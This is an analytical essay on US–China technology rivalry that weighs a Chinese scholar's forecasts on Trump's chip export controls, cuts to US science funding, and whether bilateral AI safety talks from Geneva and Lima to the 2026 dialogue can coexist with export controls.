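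Export controls probably account for part of the remaining gap, though nobody can say exactly how much. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produces small amounts of near-frontier chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, by repeating the printing step several times on older immersion machines. This process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, and as few as a fifth of the chips may work. AEI wants Washington to close this loophole. The Commission had recommended restricting the same class of machine in 2021, though it wanted narrower controls in another respect.

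### Trump's second term

A week before Trump returned to office in January 2025, Li expected the rivalry in technology to intensify. Li thought Trump might expand export controls, press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment further, and launch something like the Clean Network plan against Chinese smart products. Li also worried that Trump's team might help Congress revive measures such as restrictions on technology investment in China and on Chinese companies' role in American drug research, which lawmakers had recently left out of their spending and defence bills.

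Li saw some hope in what they called Trump's "immediate interests first" style. Trump had spoken well of TikTok, and Li thought the technology leaders around him, such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, might make policy more rational.

The TikTok dispute went much as Li expected. A law required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and Li doubted that Trump could undo the forced sale. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and in September 2025 he approved a plan that kept the app running but required ByteDance to give up control of the American business to a venture with mostly American owners.

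Chip controls were a bigger surprise, because Li had expected Trump to tighten them. At first he did, and in April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with Biden's limits. That summer it reversed the decision in return for a share of the revenue, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200. After Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, Brainard (2025) argued in *America's Self-Defeating China Strategy* that Trump had broken with Biden's policy and seemed to have "forsaken the strategic direction of his own first term". Brainard, formerly Biden's chief economic adviser, was not a neutral observer, but the chip sales support this view.

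Washington has since tightened one important control. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Trump has been willing to sell China some advanced chips while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent others abroad.

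Li deserves only limited credit for forecasting tighter controls with possible exceptions, because such a forecast is hard to get wrong. Li's description of Trump's style was more useful than the list of likely measures. Li had described Trump as putting immediate interests first, and Trump did so when he permitted chip sales in return for a share of the revenue, though Li had been writing about TikTok rather than the technology at the centre of the rivalry.

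### Trump and American science

By November 2025 Li was more concerned with Trump's treatment of American research than with his treatment of Chinese companies. Li (2025), in *How Trump Is Draining America's Scientific Vitality*, argues that Trump has forgotten that science made the United States powerful. Li attributes Trump's hostility to science to his belief that research money supports progressive causes, his resentment of scientists who contradicted him during the pandemic, and many of his supporters' distrust of experts. In Li's view, Trump also thinks like a businessman and prefers applied technology with quick returns to basic research. Li expects American science to become more inward-looking and more commercial, and to lose people to Canada, Europe and perhaps China.

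Some of Li's details are unreliable. Li calls Robert F. Kennedy Jr. the director of the National Institutes of Health, but Kennedy is the health secretary. Li also says, citing the journal Nature, that 75 per cent of American scientists are thinking of leaving the country. That figure comes from a voluntary poll of readers, and unhappy scientists were probably more likely to respond.

The budget requests give Li's argument better support. For 2026 Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion, a 57 per cent reduction. For 2027 he asked for $4.0 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

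However, they seem to reflect Trump's preference for a few technologies, above all AI, more than a preference for applied over basic research. The foundation's 2026 request would have raised AI funding by 3 per cent and kept quantum research level, but it would have cut funding for chips and microelectronics by 54 per cent and for advanced manufacturing by 65 per cent, though both are applied fields. The 2027 request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology would raise AI funding by $17 million while cutting the agency's total by more than half, though about two-thirds of that cut comes from ending one-off projects.

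The administration sees its policy very differently. The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026) invokes Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which led to the creation of the National Science Foundation. This is hard to reconcile with two requests to cut the foundation's budget by more than half. The timing is also awkward because China was expected to overtake the United States in total research funding in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution.

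So far Congress has prevented most of the damage Li fears, at least to the foundation's budget. It appropriated $8.75 billion for 2026, more than twice what Trump had requested. In January 2025 Li had described Congress mainly as a source of extreme measures against China and had looked to the technology leaders around Trump for moderation, but on research funding Congress moderated Trump.

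## Whether AI safety cooperation can survive export controls

China and the United States have continued to discuss AI safety while Washington has kept tightening export controls, but neither has yet agreed to give up much. In January 2024, Li argued that the controls would damage such talks but not make them impossible. This was ten weeks after Biden's executive order on AI and two months after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco to start a government dialogue on the subject.

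### Why Li thinks AI is a harder case

Li (2024), in *Navigating the Complex World of AI*, grants that the US and Chinese governments agree in principle. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union called AI a common challenge. But Washington was also trying to keep China from getting the most advanced AI technology. Li writes that this "will inevitably affect the atmosphere of dialogue and cooperation" and lead to misunderstandings and bad judgments.

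According to Li, the US government argues that competition need not spoil cooperation. The United States and China argued fiercely about climate change and cybersecurity but eventually cooperated on both. Li replies that AI differs from these issues in ways that change over time.

- **Near term:** Nobody can yet measure AI's benefits and risks accurately, but every government can see that the benefits may be huge. None can afford to fall behind, so they treat the risks as secondary and resist rules as binding as those on climate change or cybercrime. Other countries will therefore put little pressure on Washington and Beijing to cooperate.
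- **Medium term:** AI will spread in many directions, because much of its progress comes from open-source work that scientists in different countries share. Li expects these "transnational tech elites" to have more direct influence over AI than countries or companies do. Agreements between governments won't be enough to protect the public, and it will be harder to trace where a danger came from.
- **Long term:** AI may bring a great and sudden danger. Li cites experts who think the biggest risk is that AI gets out of control, proliferates and destroys human societies. A breakthrough could cause this before any regulator expected it.

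Li concludes that "the most important risks of AI don't come from international competition" and that export controls "simply cannot eliminate strategic risks".

Export controls can't eliminate the risk of losing control of AI, and few people think they can, but they could make it larger or smaller. They might reduce the risk by limiting how many developers can train the most powerful models. Li's better argument is that they might increase it, since a divided technological world could leave some lines of development out of sight of regulators and leading experts.

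Li's claim about competition also fits badly with the rest of the article. Li says that in the near term governments neglect the risks because they fear falling behind, which makes competition one of the causes of that neglect.

Li's medium-term forecast was about half right. The strongest models still come from a few companies, and governments can control them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to restrict foreign access to two of its models (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). But open models have spread much as Li expected, and many of them are Chinese. Users can download and modify these models without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. Li wants both to limit proliferation and to keep the world's technology undivided, but doesn't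 say what to do when these aims conflict.

Li recommends that the two governments sort AI risks by period and level and deal with the most serious strategic ones first. Li also wants engineers, academics and think tanks in both countries to hold their own discussions and do joint research. This follows from the medium-term argument, because if scientists shape AI more than governments do, talks between governments will leave out some of the people who shape it.

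Li was interested in AI risk before the San Francisco agreement. In April 2023, Li wrote that AI could free people from repetitive work and speed up innovation, but that nobody was immune from its social effects and security threats. Li isn't alone in this concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a Chinese warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction.

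Li was more hopeful by the end of 2024. In *Is there room for China-U.S. cooperation in AI technologies?*, Li (2024) proposed joint work on medical data, new drugs, climate monitoring, self-driving vehicles and training, and common standards for AI. Li took the first round of government talks, held that May, as a sign that both countries saw the need to cooperate, and did not mention export controls. This may not mean that Li had changed their mind, since the piece was a short answer for a video series on the state-run site China.org.cn, where a complaint about chips might have seemed out of place.

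### Safety and rivalry in Biden's order

Li's January 2024 article does not discuss Biden's executive order of October 2023, though much of the order dealt with the kinds of risk that worried Li. Its main provisions on the most powerful models were these:

- **Testing standards:** The Commerce Department had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and for "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The text, which the technology site HackerNoon reprinted in Chinese, also called for ways to measure whether models could do harm in cybersecurity and biology.
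- **Safety-test reporting:** Developers of models that posed serious risks to national security, the economy or public health had to share their test results with the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence.
- **A computing threshold:** Until officials set a different one, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.
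- **Foreign cloud customers:** The Commerce Department was to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The testing standards are plainly about safety, and would make sense even if China had no AI industry. The cloud rule is mostly about rivals, since an American customer training the same model would not trigger it. Safety-test reporting served both purposes, because developers had to tell officials what their models could do and how they protected them from theft.

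Even the cloud rule only asked for information. Washington's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres goes much further, because it requires a licence.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the chip controls in place. For a time, Washington restricted China's AI more firmly than it supervised its own, which is close to what Li had complained about. By July 2026, Trump had signed a new order setting up a framework for the government and AI companies to jointly manage the risks of the companies' models.

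Chinese reactions to Biden's order were mostly about rivalry. Global Times' *Biden signs executive order on AI regulation* (2023) reported that Chinese observers found the new rules narrow-minded and feared that they would turn AI into a political tool. Li was not one of the two experts named in the article.

Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences objected to a White House promise to "counter adversaries' military use of AI" and said that Chinese rules put more stress on benefiting people and preventing risks. But the promise in the White House announcement referred to a national security memorandum that officials had yet to write. Liu Gang, an economist at Nankai University, was milder, saying that both countries' rules were only general guidance and praising Britain for inviting China to its AI safety summit.

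Li and these experts all wanted international cooperation. But Wang worried mainly about how the United States intended to use AI, while Li gave more space to what AI might do regardless of who built it.

### The American case for doing both

American officials mostly want chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China, and seldom claim that the controls will prevent an AI catastrophe. In a December 2023 speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." On this view, controls and safety talks serve different purposes, and Washington can pursue both.

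MacCarthy and Schonander defend keeping AI safety cooperation separate from export controls. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few specific dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither government would have to give anything up, so there would be nothing to trade for chips. They quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls so that the United States keeps the largest possible lead. He says these controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

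However, McGuire also wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with modest limits on American AI. Beijing could reasonably ask how these differ from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington not to use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do. They also advise against pressing China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to make its industry less competitive.

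In May 2026 Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, said that there would probably be no AI talks with China if China were winning the technology race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, export controls help the talks by preserving the American lead. But the United States was also ahead between mid-2024 and mid-2026, when the two governments held no formal AI dialogue, so a lead is not enough to produce talks.

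### From Geneva to Lima

The first government talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went roughly as Li had feared. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had warned that without common objectives the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances". According to China Daily, the Chinese delegation used the meeting to state its position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander put much of the blame on who attended. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to see the dialogue as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Li had presented the climate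 comparison as an American idea, but the Chinese government seems to have acted on it too.

These explanations are compatible with Li's, since officials who want to improve the whole relationship will naturally bring up its worst problem. But the explanations also suggest that the controls spoiled the meeting partly because Beijing chose to raise them there.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called this a big victory for Biden, after China had reportedly resisted all nuclear arms talks for months. The wider chip controls of 2022 had not prevented the agreement, though Washington tightened them again two weeks later.

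But neither government had to concede much to make the statement. The Biden administration had adopted the same principle the month before, alongside the national security memorandum that the 2023 order had called for. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons. The statement includes no way to check that either government is keeping its word. According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, verification problems and a lack of trust are still obstacles to anything more concrete on AI and nuclear weapons.

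The *China Daily* editorial *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (January 2025) argued that Biden had favoured competition and confrontation. That was too harsh so soon after Lima, but it shows how new controls can overshadow a modest agreement.

### The talks under Trump

The next push came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos "spooked" the Trump administration into opening a dialogue with China. This fits Li's prediction that other countries would not be the ones to force the two governments to talk. It also bears out Li's warning about sudden breakthroughs, though the danger here was misuse rather than loss of control.

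Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to a new dialogue on AI. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reported that Bessent wanted best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", while a Chinese spokesperson spoke of the progress of human civilisation. Both governments played down chips. According to Fudan University's account of the summit, the US trade representative said export controls were "not a major topic of discussion", and Trump said China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own. If China does want fewer American chips, controls on selling them should become less of an obstacle to talks, though controls on renting them abroad may remain one.

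Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first session, held in September, was part of the eighth round of trade talks. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a separate technical forum. Covering both subjects in the same negotiations makes it harder for Washington to argue that AI safety is separate from economic rivalry.

Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

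In November the two policies moved forward in the same week. On Monday the 16th the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, this time including overseas data centres. On Thursday Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", almost exactly the American position Li had disputed nearly three years earlier.

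The governments still disagree about where the talks should lead. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for "globally applicable rules and standards", as the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as taking opposite positions.

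### Whether the talks count against Li

These talks show that Li was wrong to write that controls would "inevitably" harm the atmosphere. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging within days of the new chip restrictions. Still, Li never predicted that the governments would stop talking, and recommended that they talk more.

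Li's argument looks stronger on what the talks have achieved. The two governments have promised to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, which both presumably wanted to do anyway, and to warn each other about accidents. Neither has agreed to slow down, open its models to inspection or give up an advantage. Xiao Qian (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), defends such dialogue, arguing that it can manage shared risks even though it can't end strategic competition. This defence is reasonable but sets a fairly low standard for the talks.

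The dispute over Mythos is the clearest case of rivalry getting in the way of safety. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. By July 2026 the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they don't want it on the agenda because granting it is politically impossible in Washington. There is also a good security reason for refusing, which is that the model can help attackers as well as defenders find flaws, and Washington has no way to check how a Chinese institution would use it.

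Export controls are only part of the reason for the meagre results. Verifying agreements and choosing the right officials would be difficult even if China could buy every chip it wanted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through. Lifting the controls would remove one of Beijing's main grievances, but it would solve none of these problems.

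The incident channel will be a better test of Li's argument than another joint statement. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, so the channel could be valuable. But to use it, a government would have to tell its main rival that one of its models had failed, and perhaps reveal how capable that model was. If either government reports such a failure while the chip controls are in force, Washington will have much better evidence that competition and cooperation can be kept separate.
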